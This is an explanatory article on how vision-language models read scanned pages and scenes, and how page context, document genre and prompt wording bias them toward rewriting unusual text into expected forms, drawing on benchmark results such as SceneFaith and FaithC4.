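# How page context, document genre and prompt wording bias what AI models read

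## How a vision-language model reads a page and what can bias it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies and archives use VLMs to transcribe scanned pages and to extract single facts from them, such as the total on an invoice or the end date of a contract. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into machine-readable characters, existed long before VLMs. "Traditional OCR" means OCR software that doesn't use a large language model.

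VLMs sometimes make errors that are hard to notice because the output is what a reader would expect on such a page. For example, a model may transcribe an unusual payment term on an invoice as the usual one. The target text is the characters the model has to read, and a literal reading reproduces them exactly, including any errors printed on the page. Priming is a shift in what the model reads caused by anything other than the pixels of the target text, which can include a picture beside a word, the sentence around it, the type of document or the prompt.

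### From page image to text

A vision encoder, which is a neural network, first turns the image of the page into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). In the common design, described in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and runs the sequence through layers of self-attention, an operation that lets each patch draw on every other. The output is a sequence of "visual tokens", each of which holds information from other patches as well as its own. The visual token for the "80" in "Net 80 days" may already contain some information about the words on either side and the company logo at the top of the page.

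Alibaba's Qwen models are a useful example because their developers publish the design. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder takes a patch every 14 pixels and then groups the features of four neighbouring patches. That makes one visual token per square of 28 by 28 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch would come to roughly 2,800 tokens, and each square would span two or three letters of ten-point type, so the language model does not receive the page letter by letter. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step, in which a small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, which gives it finer visual detail.

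*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL combines the page image with the prompt. The patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token. That context also contains the instruction "transcribe this page" and anything else the user has typed. Other VLMs connect image and text differently, but in all of them the language model can use both while it writes.

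Writing then proceeds one token at a time. Vo gives the rule as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = P(t₁ | v) × P(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Here v is the sequence of visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ are the text tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and its output so far. It then picks the most probable token or samples one from these probabilities, appends it to the output, and repeats.

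Suppose a page says "Payment terms: Net 80 days", and the model, whose vocabulary splits numbers into digits, has written "Payment terms: Net". If it writes "3" next instead of "8", it will very likely continue with "0" and "days", since both fit the page and the text so far. The basic procedure has no step for going back to check the digit. The mistake also becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a later line that depends on the payment term may be consistent with the wrong number.

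The model's expectations come mostly from text. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL starts from the weights of Qwen2.5, which was trained on text before it saw any images. It learned which words tend to follow which, and visual training builds on that knowledge without erasing it. Qwen3-VL's developers deliberately kept text-only data in its training to preserve this knowledge. A model's language prior is the probability it gives to a piece of text before taking the visual evidence into account. Some of the OCR training may also add to this prior. For one large set of OCR training images, the Qwen Team took labels from specialised OCR models and had Qwen2.5-VL refine them, with no human annotation. If those models corrected odd spellings, Qwen3-VL could have learned to do the same.

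### What traditional OCR does differently

A traditional OCR engine straightens and cleans the scan, finds the lines and words, and often separates the characters. It then compares each shape with stored letter forms, or with features such as strokes and closed loops, and produces a ranked list of candidates. If the 8 has smudged, the list might hold 8, B and 3, and the shape comparison doesn't rank the 3 higher even though invoices usually have 30. Newer engines use neural networks that recognise a whole line at once.

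However, these systems also use knowledge of language. Many engines check their output against a lexicon, a list of permitted words, and Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, uses its dictionary when determining where one character ends and the next begins. Others use the frequency of word pairs, because "Washington, D.C." is far more common than "Washington DOC". Engines built for invoices or licence plates can apply rules about what a field may contain. A rule that accepted only 15, 30, 60 or 90 days as a payment term would exclude an 80, just as a VLM could.

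Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) note in *When VLMs Trust Context* that many conventional recognisers of scene text (the words on signs and products in photographs) use linguistic information to resolve ambiguous characters. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) write in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that traditional OCR has essentially no language prior, which fairly describes how the engines they tested behaved but is too strong as a claim about all such engines. VLMs differ from conventional recognisers in how much linguistic information they use and where it is held. A lexicon is a bounded list separate from the recogniser, whereas in a VLM the network that processes the image also holds the expectations about the text, and these extend beyond single words to contract clauses and whatever the prompt mentions.

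### Weighing the print against the context

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human readers, who identify letters more accurately inside words than in isolation. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (McClelland, 2013) reviews that work and sets out the standard way to think about it, Bayes' formula, which multiplies how probable each reading was beforehand by how well the evidence fits it.

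For two candidate readings, A and B, the formula is easiest to use as a sum of logarithms. Let v now stand for the visual evidence from the target text alone, and c for the context, meaning the rest of the page, the prompt and the tokens already written. Then:

log( P(A | v, c) / P(B | v, c) ) = log( P(v | A) / P(v | B) ) + log( P(A | c) / P(B | c) )

The log-odds of reading A over B equal the visual log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds from context. The visual term measures how much better the pixels fit A than B. The context term is the language prior expressed as a comparison, and it measures how much more probable A was than B without those pixels.

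The derivation starts with Bayes' theorem, which makes the probability of A given v and c proportional to P(v | A, c) × P(A | c). If context doesn't affect how the characters look once the text is fixed, P(v | A, c) is just P(v | A). Dividing the expression for A by the one for B cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*, a neuroscience paper, follows the same steps for sight and sound and calls the outcome a classical result of probability theory.

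The middle step depends on the assumption that the visual evidence is independent of the context once the text is fixed. This is roughly right for ink on paper. A printed "80" looks much the same on an invoice as in a letter, apart from differences in typeface and print quality that come with the type of document.

An invented invoice prints "Net 80 days" where "Net 30 days" is usual. The digits are a little blurred, so the pixels favour 80 by 20 to 1, while the context favours 30 by 50 to 1. The combined odds are 50/20, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of 30, which is a probability of about 71%. In base-10 logarithms, with positive values favouring 80, the sum is 1.30 − 1.70 = −0.40. If a sharper image favours 80 by 1,000 to 1, the sum becomes 3.00 − 1.70 = 1.30, which is 20 to 1 in favour of 80, or about 95%.

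| Condition of the digits | Visual evidence for 80 | Context odds for 30 | Combined odds | Favoured reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible | 1:1 | 50:1 | 50:1 for 30 | 30, about 98% |
| Slightly blurred | 20:1 | 50:1 | 2.5:1 for 30 | 30, about 71% |
| Clear | 1,000:1 | 50:1 | 20:1 for 80 | 80, about 95% |
| Clear, with a very strong prior | 1,000:1 | 5,000:1 | 5:1 for 30 | 30, about 83% |

When the digits are illegible, a reader has only the context to go on, and it is a good guide. If 50 out of every 51 such invoices print 30, a reader who always guesses 30 will be right about 98% of the time. But every error will fall on an invoice that prints something else, and those may be the invoices an auditor is looking for.

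The same prior does harm when text is clear but unusual. The page already contains the information needed for a literal reading, so context can only pull the model away from it. The model favors the expected reading whenever the odds for it from context exceed the odds against it from the pixels. This can happen even with print that looks clear to a person, either because the encoder passes on less detail than the eye gets or because the prior is extreme. McClelland writes that many perceptual biases in people can similarly come from probability estimates that hold in the real world but fail in the particular experiment. Knowing that invoices usually show 30, for example, doesn't help in reading one that shows 80.

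The transcript also depends on how the model picks each token. McClelland distinguishes maximising, which always chooses the most probable alternative, from matching, which chooses each alternative as often as its probability. For the slightly blurred invoice, a VLM that always takes the top token would write 30 on every run, and the transcript would not show that 80 had a probability of 29%. A VLM that samples in proportion to the probabilities would write 80 in about three runs out of ten. Getting the same answer from repeated requests is therefore weak evidence that the answer is on the page.

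This account is an idealisation. A VLM does not store the visual term separately. Its visual tokens mix information from across the page before they reach the language model, so context can alter the visual evidence for "80" as well as the odds that evidence is weighed against. Movellan and McClelland (2001), in *The Morton-Massaro law of information integration*, report that the ratios of people's responses often factor into one component per source of information, and show that models fit this pattern if their channels stay separate. Self-attention over the whole page fits that condition poorly. McClelland also shows that a softmax unit, the type of function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities, can compute Bayes' formula exactly if its weights are the logarithms of the right probabilities, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a VLM's weights will take those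 values.

The formula is still useful for predicting the direction of two effects. A model should give the expected reading more often when the visual evidence is weaker or the prior is stronger. Cheng and colleagues found both tendencies with misspelt words in generated scenes. Blurring the target word raised the rate of substitution, and substitution was also more common when the preference for the conventional spelling was larger.

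### Where context comes from

Five things can feed the context term when a VLM reads a document, and they enter by different routes.

The model receives the visual surroundings of the target text (logos, pictures, the object the text sits on) through the visual tokens. It receives the running text twice, first as part of the image and again as tokens once it has transcribed it. On the invented invoice, an issue date of 1 March and a due date of 31 March would make the model more likely to read 30, while a due date of 20 May would make it more likely to read 80, so running text can also favour the correct reading. Genre influences the reading through what the model has learned about documents of that type, especially boilerplate, the standard wording that recurs from one document to the next, such as "Net 30 days".

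The other two, requested fields and prompt content, come from the person making the request. Requested fields are often given as a schema, a formal list of the fields, types and constraints that the output must follow. A schema with a field called "payment term" implies that the document has one, and a strict schema can rule out any output that leaves the field empty. Prompt content covers facts and hints in the request, such as a remark that this supplier normally gives 30 days to pay. The language model receives this remark as text in its context, like the words it has transcribed, even though the remark may have nothing to do with the page.

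### Three failures behind one output

An output of "Net 30 days" can be wrong in three different ways, and the string itself gives no clue which one has occurred.

Rewriting replaces clearly printed text with a more expected form, as when a page reads "Net 80 days" and the model returns 30. Completing hidden text happens when a stain or fold covers the number and the model fills in 30 without marking the gap. Even if the guess is correct, the model has presented it as a reading. Lee and colleagues distinguish between filling in text the model cannot see and overriding text it can see. A sharper scan of an undamaged copy would fix the hidden number but not the rewritten one, which was already legible.

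The third failure occurs when the requested text isn't on the page. The invoice states no payment term, the schema has a field for one, and the model returns 30. The visual term of the formula has nothing to compare here, because the choice is between some value and none. In text-only tests, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found that required fields lead models to invent values for information missing from the input. An extraction system needs a way to report that a value is absent, usually null. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark from February, counts a value returned where the correct answer is null as a hallucination, and a failure to return a value that is present as an omission. A separate benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), requires null for any field the document doesn't answer.

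Both the stained number and the missing term are "invented values", since the model could not have read either one off the page. But checking the stained number means deciding whether the characters are legible, while checking the missing term means searching the whole document to establish that it is not there. A plain error rate counts both together with rewriting, and a test showing that a model avoids one of these three failures doesn't show that it avoids the other two.

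## The same word in different visual surroundings

Rewriting is the easiest of the three failures to study on its own, because a researcher can print a word clearly, choose what surrounds it and check which spelling the model returns. Cheng and colleagues did this with SceneFaith, a September 2026 benchmark of 781 computer-generated scenes. Each scene has one misspelt word on a sign, label, board or product, and the rest of the picture fits the intended word. In a typical scene, a sign beside a dolphin reads "dolphiin".

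### How SceneFaith works

To make each image, the team chose an ordinary word and a matching scene, then changed the word's spelling. They doubled, dropped, added or swapped letters, replaced letters with similar-looking digits, or altered the spacing. The image generator gpt-image-2 drew the altered word into the scene, and a red outline marks it for the model being tested to read. The images span 17 categories, and the largest are animals (109 images), recipes (91) and plants (87).

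One quality check ensured that the correct spelling appeared nowhere else in the picture, so a model couldn't copy it from another sign. Another required a blind reading of the cropped target, without the scene, to recover the odd spelling before an image went into the set, so the print is legible at least at the scale of the crop.

All 15 models received the same prompt, which was to read the text inside the red outline and return only that text. The prompt contained no warning about misspellings. The team set the temperature to 0, so each model should choose the most probable token at every step.

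Scoring compares the model's answer z with the printed string y and the conventional spelling c, after a clean-up step ν that mainly tidies white space:

- Literal (L) if ν(z) = ν(y)
- Canonical (C) if ν(z) = ν(c)
- Other (O) in every remaining case

The three rates add up to 100%, and the canonical rate is the rewriting rate. The label "canonical" describes only the output, so it applies both when a model mistakes one letter for another and happens to produce the dictionary spelling, and when it detects the odd letter and replaces it.

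### Rewriting on clear images

Every model rewrote some of the words on clear images. The rates ran from 8.45% to 58.51%, with a mean of 26.35%.

| Model | Literal, clear | Canonical, clear | Other, clear | Canonical, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 90.14% | 8.45% | 1.41% | 20.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.02% | 12.16% | 2.82% | 22.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.10% | 19.46% | 2.43% | 40.20% |
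| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.23% | 19.46% | 18.31% | 26.76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.35% | 29.58% | 3.07% | 45.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.50% | 44.43% | 8.07% | 51.47% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.27% | 58.51% | 9.22% | 60.51% |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct rewrote the same share of words, but GPT-5.5 read 16 percentage points more of them correctly because Qwen made many more errors of other kinds. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of the 713 "other" outputs and found that 66 were near-misses in spelling, 30 contained extra text and 4 named something else. Some with extra text may have included the right word, so the literal rates could be slightly too low.

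The six closed models averaged 14.94% and the nine open ones 33.96%, though the two groups also differ in size and training. These figures are not error rates for ordinary signs, because every target in the set is misspelt and every scene favours the corrected spelling.

A model with a strong enough bias toward real words would correct "dolphiin" even on a blank card, so a high rewriting rate doesn't show that the scene contributed. To separate the effect of the scene from that bias, researchers have to keep the word the same and change its surroundings.

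### Identical pixels in two scenes

The cleanest test uses 150 pairs of images. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues pasted the same opaque patch, including the lettering, local background and red outline, at the same spot on two canvases, so only the pixels outside the patch differ. One canvas shows a scene that fits the conventional word. The other presents the printed string as an identifier, the sort of text people copy exactly.

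Across eleven models, the mean rewriting rate was 6.85% in the identifier scenes and 11.15% in the matching scenes. Literal accuracy fell from 89.70% to 85.39%, while other errors stayed at 3.45%, so the matching scenes produced more dictionary spellings without making the models worse at reading in general. Nine of the eleven models rewrote more in the matching scenes. For five of those nine, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was entirely above zero, without correcting for the eleven comparisons. GPT-5.2 had the largest increase, from 7.33% to 17.33%.

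This is good evidence that surroundings alone can change what a model reads. It's less clear how much of the 4.3-point difference comes from the matching scene making models more likely to read the dictionary word, because the identifier scene probably makes them less likely to. The team partly addressed this by giving eight of the models a third version, in which the patch sat in a mismatched scene from the same category. All eight rewrote more in the matching scene than in the mismatched one, but the gaps were small, and only the two largest Qwen models had intervals entirely above zero. Averaging the published rates for those eight models gives about 5.8% in identifier scenes, 7.2% in mismatched scenes and 10.5% in matching scenes. This rough comparison suggests that most of the effect comes from the scene fitting the word.

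Two models showed no scene effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one word in 150 in each kind of scene, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (apparently the model listed as Gemini 3.1 Flash in the main results) rewrote two. These models may still be affected by the scene, because a test that produces so few errors has little power to show what causes them. On the main benchmark they rewrote 12.16% and 8.45% of targets, so the pasted patches seem to be easier to read than lettering drawn into a scene.

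### Greying out the surroundings

The team next removed the scene instead of replacing it. They painted everything outside the red outline a uniform grey and left the target at its original size and position. They tested four models on grey versions of all 781 images. The table gives the rewriting rates for these images and for cropped and blurred ones.

| Model | Full image | Grey surroundings | Crop | Full image, blurred target | Grey surroundings, blurred target |
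|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.58% | 11.01% | 5.63% | 45.33% | 20.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.96% | 2.43% | 2.18% | 18.44% | 10.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.16% | 2.56% | 3.59% | 22.66% | 11.40% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.43% | 24.33% | 7.55% | 51.47% | 25.61% |

With the scene greyed out, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, and its literal accuracy rose from 67.35% to 84.25%. The other three models also improved on both measures. Across the four, rewriting fell by between 45% (Qwen) and 79% (Claude). The scene can't have caused the rewriting that remained. Most of that presumably came from the models' preference for real words, and some from misread letters.

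Painting the surroundings grey removes the scene's meaning, but it also removes nearby text, clutter and anything else that competes with the target word. The drop therefore measures sensitivity to everything around the word, whereas the paired scenes come closer to measuring the effect of what the scene depicts.

When Cheng and colleagues put the same patches from the 150-word set on plain grey, nine of the eleven models rewrote no more than they had in the matching scene, but the other two rewrote far more. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct went from 8.00% in the matching scene to 25.33% on grey, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B Instruct went from 16.67% to 36.67%. Removing the scene could not have raised these rates if scenes only ever pushed models towards the dictionary word. Perhaps a word on plain grey is so unlike the training images that these two models fall back on their language prior. Neither was among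 the four models in the 781-image test, so that test's four-out-of-four result doesn't extend to them.

A counting experiment independently supports the main finding. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five VLMs altered versions of familiar things and asked them to count details, such as the stripes on an Adidas-like logo that had four instead of three. Mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% when the team removed the backgrounds, and the share of answers that gave the familiar number fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The comparison is limited because the task was counting rather than reading, and because the team redrew the flags and game boards instead of masking them. But they also found that altered leg counts could be told from normal ones with 95.26% accuracy using only the vision encoders' output. For that task, at least, the visual evidence seems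 to reach the language model but be overridden there.

A busy scene might cause errors by taking attention away from the letters. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers inside two VLMs and found that layers with more attention on the text region were less likely to favour the wrong token. Applying this to SceneFaith is a guess, because the study measured a correlation and did not vary the surroundings.

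### Cropping to the target

Cropping gives the lowest rewriting rates for three of the four models, but it is the weakest test of context because the word also fills more of the image. The crop keeps the red outline and a small margin, and the team enlarged it where necessary. A model like Qwen3-VL then represents the word with more visual tokens.

Grey surroundings reduced Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking's rewriting from 44.43% to 24.33%, and cropping reduced it to 7.55%. The grey mask had already removed the content of the scene, so the further drop of about 17 points must come from scale and framing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on crops than with grey surroundings. The crop figures may also make all four models look slightly better than they are, because the team kept only images whose targets had passed a blind reading from a crop.

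### When the characters are weak

Cheng and colleagues also blurred the target and left the scene sharp. They used more blur for larger lettering. The moderate blur had a standard deviation of 0.03 times the height of the red box, with a minimum of 1.2 pixels, so a box 100 pixels high got a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

All 15 models rewrote more words under moderate blur than on clear images, and the mean share of targets rewritten rose from about 26% to 37%. GPT-5.5's rate roughly doubled, from 19.46% to 40.20%. InternVL3-38B already rewrote more than half the words, and its rate rose by only two points, which could be chance. Four models were also tested with mild and strong blur, at half and twice the moderate width. Under strong blur they rewrote between 43% and 61% of targets. Mild blur had much less effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote slightly fewer words than on clear images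 (10.37% against 12.16%).

All of these numbers call for caution because the team did not fully check that the blurred words were still readable. Some of the dictionary spellings may be completions of text the model could no longer see.

Blurring the target in both the full and the greyed-out images tests whether the scene has more influence when the characters are hard to read. It seems to have more influence for two models. Blur raised GPT-5.2's rewriting by 15.75 points with the scene present and by 9.86 points with it greyed out. For Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, the increases were 7.04 and 1.28 points. For Gemini and Claude, the scene made a difference of less than two points.

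Blur reduced GPT-5.2's literal accuracy by about 17 points with the scene present and 16 points without it, and Cheng and colleagues could not establish a difference for any of the four models. The scene mainly affected which wrong answers the models gave. With the scene in view, nearly all the words that GPT-5.2 misread because of blur became dictionary words, while on a grey background many became a different misspelling.

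Dividing the canonical rate by the literal rate gives the odds of the dictionary spelling, which can be compared with the formula for weighing print against context. The ratio of these odds with and without the scene shows how strongly the scene influences the reading. For GPT-5.2, the scene multiplied the odds by about 3.4 on clear text and 3.0 on blurred text. With blur, the multiplier fell from 4.0 to 1.9 for Gemini and from 5.4 to 2.3 for Claude, but rose from 2.6 to 3.3 for Qwen. These odds pool 781 words of very different difficulty, so they are only a rough guide, but they give little reason to think that models generally give the scene more weight as print gets worse. Blur can increase rewriting simply because the letters provide weaker evidence against the dictionary spelling, even if the scene's influence doesn't grow.

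In SceneFaith the scene always points to the wrong spelling. Outside such a test it usually points to the right one, and engineers have tried to use this. *CLIPTER* (Aberdam, Bensaïd and colleagues, 2023) gave information about the whole image to recognisers that had previously received only cropped words, because surroundings help with poor-quality text.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, trained two Qwen3-VL models on videos that volunteers filmed while walking backwards from an object, so that the same text shrank from legible to barely visible. After training, the smaller model correctly read 70% of words, up from 57%, and inserted 0.80 words per word actually on the object, down from 1.83. Models can therefore improve at reading barely visible text without inventing more words. Tang and Shin attribute the gain partly to contextual cues, but they did not test the models with those cues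 removed. Their attention measurements suggest that some of the gain came from attending to small print that the original models had skipped.

### Which words models rewrite

Some words fared much worse than others under the same conditions. To estimate how strongly language alone favours the correction, Cheng and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small text-only language model. They computed

D = ℓ(c) − ℓ(y)

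where ℓ is the log-probability of a spelling, averaged over four neutral opening phrases. D is large when the conventional spelling is far more probable than the printed one. In the fifth of images with the smallest gap, models rewrote 20.47% of targets, and in the fifth with the largest gap they rewrote 38.03%. The correlation is modest (0.255), and DistilGPT2's preferences are only a stand-in for those of the VLMs. How common the conventional word was in itself had no clear effect once the gap was in the analysis. This fits the log-odds formula, in which only the comparison between the two readings counts.

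In SceneFaith, models rewrote longer misspelled words more often, changing 14.27% of those with four or five letters and 45.02% of those with ten or more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on rendered document pages, where the model they probed rewrote only words of up to seven letters. The results probably differ because the studies misspelled words differently. Lee and colleagues scrambled or replaced many of a word's letters, which leaves a long word looking nothing like the original, while most of SceneFaith's edits are small enough that a long word still looks almost right.

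The kind of edit mattered too. Models rewrote 59.78% of the targets when a lowercase l replaced an i, or the reverse, compared with 15.93% when two neighbouring letters were swapped. An l and an i differ by a few pixels, so even a sharp image gives weak visual evidence against the dictionary word, and we can't tell from the output whether the model corrected the word or misread it. Only 31 images had this edit, however, so they can't account for much of the overall rate.

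### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3-VL comes in "Instruct" versions, which answer directly, and "Thinking" versions, which first write out their reasoning. At two of three sizes, the Thinking version rewrote far more than the Instruct version, although one might expect the reasoning to help a model catch its own corrections.

| Size | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.46% | 37.90% |
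| 32B | 27.53% | 44.43% |
| 235B-A22B | 32.39% | 32.27% |

At the 8B size, Thinking returned the dictionary spelling for 136 words that Instruct had copied correctly, and the reverse happened for only 16. At the largest size, the counts were 49 and 54. For a sign that read "uher", the 8B Thinking model wrote down that string, marked it as doubtful and answered "usher", while the Instruct model returned "uher". In another case, a 32B Thinking model described "mont-evideo" as a likely typo but copied it anyway. Only seven of the roughly 900 Thinking outputs that ended in a dictionary spelling contained both the original and dictionary spellings in their reasoning.

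A general readiness to correct would explain the extra rewriting better than greater sensitivity to the scene. In the paired scenes, the 32B Thinking model had a larger scene effect than its Instruct counterpart (6.67 points against 2.00), but at the largest size the Instruct model had the larger effect (9.33 against 3.33). The two versions had different training, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the written reasoning itself. In the counting experiments of Vo and colleagues, longer reasoning was associated with fewer answers that matched the familiar number.

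### From signs to document pages

Some of these findings should carry over to documents. Labels and product packaging are similar to documents, and a VLM processes a scanned page with the same encoder and language model as a street scene. The crop results are relevant because a word on an A4 page takes up a tiny part of the image and may have as little visual detail as a small sign. Lee and colleagues observed rewriting on plain pages of text, so it does not require a scene.

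Models also misread text outside generated images, which makes the reliance on generated images less worrying. When Liu and colleagues edited a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", the models they tried still answered "MOTEL". Models make similar errors on their benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, which has 1,730 samples from public scene-text datasets, many with numbers, fragments and rare words. But the benchmark does not compare the same text in different surroundings, so the evidence that the scene itself causes rewriting still comes from generated images that Cheng and colleagues selected for conflict.

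The closest equivalents of a scene on a document page are letterheads, stamps and product photographs. Logos are a plausible source of bias, since *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs return brand names for logos that contain no words. That finding doesn't show whether a well-known logo at the top of an invoice would change how a model reads a slightly different company name below it. None of these experiments put the same printed characters under two letterheads, which would be the equivalent of SceneFaith's paired scenes. They also had the model read one marked word or answer one question, whereas a model transcribing a full page has hundreds of its own earlier words as context.

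The errors also differ in type. In SceneFaith the printed string is always a misspelling and the alternative is a real word, so the scene and the dictionary support the same reading. An invoice that prints "Net 80 days" contains no misspelling, and 80 is as valid a number as 30. A model that reads "dolphiin" as "dolphin" might read the 80 correctly, or it might do worse, since nothing about the string looks unusual. SceneFaith can't show which, because it has no cases in which the surroundings favour one valid reading over another.

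## The running text around a word

On a page of prose, a word is surrounded mostly by other words. After "She poured herself a cup of", a reader expects "tea" or "coffee" before looking at the next word. SceneFaith uses single marked words, so it can't show how much such expectations matter when a model transcribes a whole page.

### How earlier words favour the next one

When a model transcribes a word, it can see the earlier sentences in both the page image and the transcript it has written so far, but it can see the later sentences only in the image.

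This context supports expectations about which strings are words and which words fit the sentence. The first favours "problem" over "prbolem" on any page. Scrambling a word's letters violates both expectations, so a test of the running text alone needs to keep the words intact and change their neighbours.

A misspelling is improbable partly because models build words from tokens. Suppose a page reads "The pump has a serious prbolem". Most models have a single token for "problem" but have to assemble "prbolem" from pieces, perhaps "pr", "bo" and "lem". The prior for a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra piece lowers it. With invented numbers, "problem" might have a probability of 0.2 after those words, and the three pieces 0.01, 0.001 and 0.02. The misspelling then has a prior of 0.0000002, so context favours the dictionary spelling by a million to one, though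 clear print can still outweigh that.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses a page into very few visual tokens. In one example, the page read "it won't all be eepetadr here", with the letters of "repeated" shuffled, and the model wrote "I won't all be expected here". "Expected" is neither the printed string nor the original word, though it shares many letters with both.

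The model's own transcript could strengthen or weaken its tendency to correct misspellings. If it has corrected the first few on a page, the transcript looks like clean prose and another misspelling seems unlikely, whereas if it has copied them, the transcript is evidence that the page contains misspellings. Errors may therefore cluster. Liang and colleagues did not test this, which would require changing the transcript while keeping the page the same. They did see an extreme case of a model following its own output when they rendered long stories as images. At about 3,500 tokens of text, probably too dense for the model to resolve, DeepSeek-OCR wrote "The first time in the past" over and over.

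### FaithC4's altered pages

Lee and colleagues published FaithC4 in July 2026 to measure how faithfully models transcribe imperfect text. It has 1,455 single-page documents, with 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The team took passages from a large web crawl, altered some words and rendered the result in 9-point serif type. Every character is printed clearly, and the correct transcription keeps the altered words.

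They used three alterations, which can turn "standard" into "sdanartd" (scrambled letters), "stsndord" (lookalike letters) or "xkpmewqi" (random letters). They altered only words of four or more letters, and Chinese has no scrambled version because it doesn't put spaces between words. Each alteration changed about 5% of the characters on a page, or 4.1% to 7.7% of the words in English.

The 15 systems were two traditional OCR engines, five VLMs specialised for OCR and eight general VLMs. The general models were prompted to extract all the text, with no warning about errors. The main measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. The table averages the published rises in this rate on English pages, in percentage points.

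| Group | Scrambled | Lookalike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR (2) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| OCR-specialised VLMs (5) | 2.22 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| General VLMs (8) | 2.68 | 2.62 | 1.07 |
| General VLMs without InternVL3.5-4B (7) | 2.07 | 2.03 | 0.76 |

Traditional OCR was hardly affected. Lee and colleagues rank the specialised VLMs second and the general ones last, and the averages match this ranking. Under scrambling, however, the difference between the two groups of VLMs comes from one model, InternVL3.5-4B, which lost 6.90 points. The groups also overlap considerably. The specialised olmOCR-2-7B lost 3.42 points and MinerU2.5-Pro only 0.61, while the general GPT-5.4-mini lost 1.94.

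The Chinese and Korean averages follow the same order, with one exception. When the team replaced Korean characters at random, the traditional engine Tesseract lost 3.59 points, more than any VLM. Its word error rate on unaltered Korean pages was already 40%. Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen specialised VLM, when a literal reading matters, but that helps only if the engine can read the script.

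Gemini-3-Flash is the exception among the general models. It lost at most 0.23 points in English, about as little as the traditional engines, but 1.30 to 2.11 points in Korean. Lee and colleagues attribute the ordering of the groups to the strength of each group's language priors, but they did not measure those priors. Gemini-3-Flash's results suggest that a model can have broad knowledge of language and still copy unlikely strings.

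Larger Qwen3.5 models generally read clean pages better, but the loss from scrambling did not shrink steadily with size. Scrambling lowered scores by 1.80 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.97 at 2 billion, 1.48 at 4 billion and 1.44 at 27 billion. The 4-billion model had lost 2.29 points in the main experiment, so half-point differences between sizes mean little.

### How often models rewrote scrambled words

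In FaithC4, Lee and colleagues sorted wrong readings of scrambled words into four classes: the original word, a string within two edits of the printed one, a looser match, and something unrelated. The classes add up to 100% without counting correct readings, so the percentages are shares of errors. The researchers nevertheless describe Qwen3.5-4B as rewriting 27.4% of altered words. The model misread only 3.00% of them, so its rewriting rate is about 0.8%.

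The last column of this table multiplies the two published figures to estimate the rewriting rate.

| Model | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that were rewrites | Estimated rewriting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0.00% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
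| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

An English page had about 44 scrambled words, so Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote roughly one word on every second page.

In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues made the same kinds of alteration to 1,706 English documents from READoc, a benchmark of scientific papers and GitHub pages. Lookalike letters in the papers reduced the F1 score, a measure of word-level accuracy, by 14.18 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 12.44 points for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. When measuring how often a model returned the original of such a word, they said explicitly that they counted only failed readings. The rate was 80.16% for the larger model and 64.44% for the smaller one.

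Tesseract also returned the original word in 14.72% of its failures on words with lookalike letters in the papers, but in none of its failures on scrambled words. Some of these apparent rewrites, by VLMs as well as Tesseract, are probably misreadings, as with the l and i in SceneFaith, so scrambled words are the better test.

### Errors on words nobody altered

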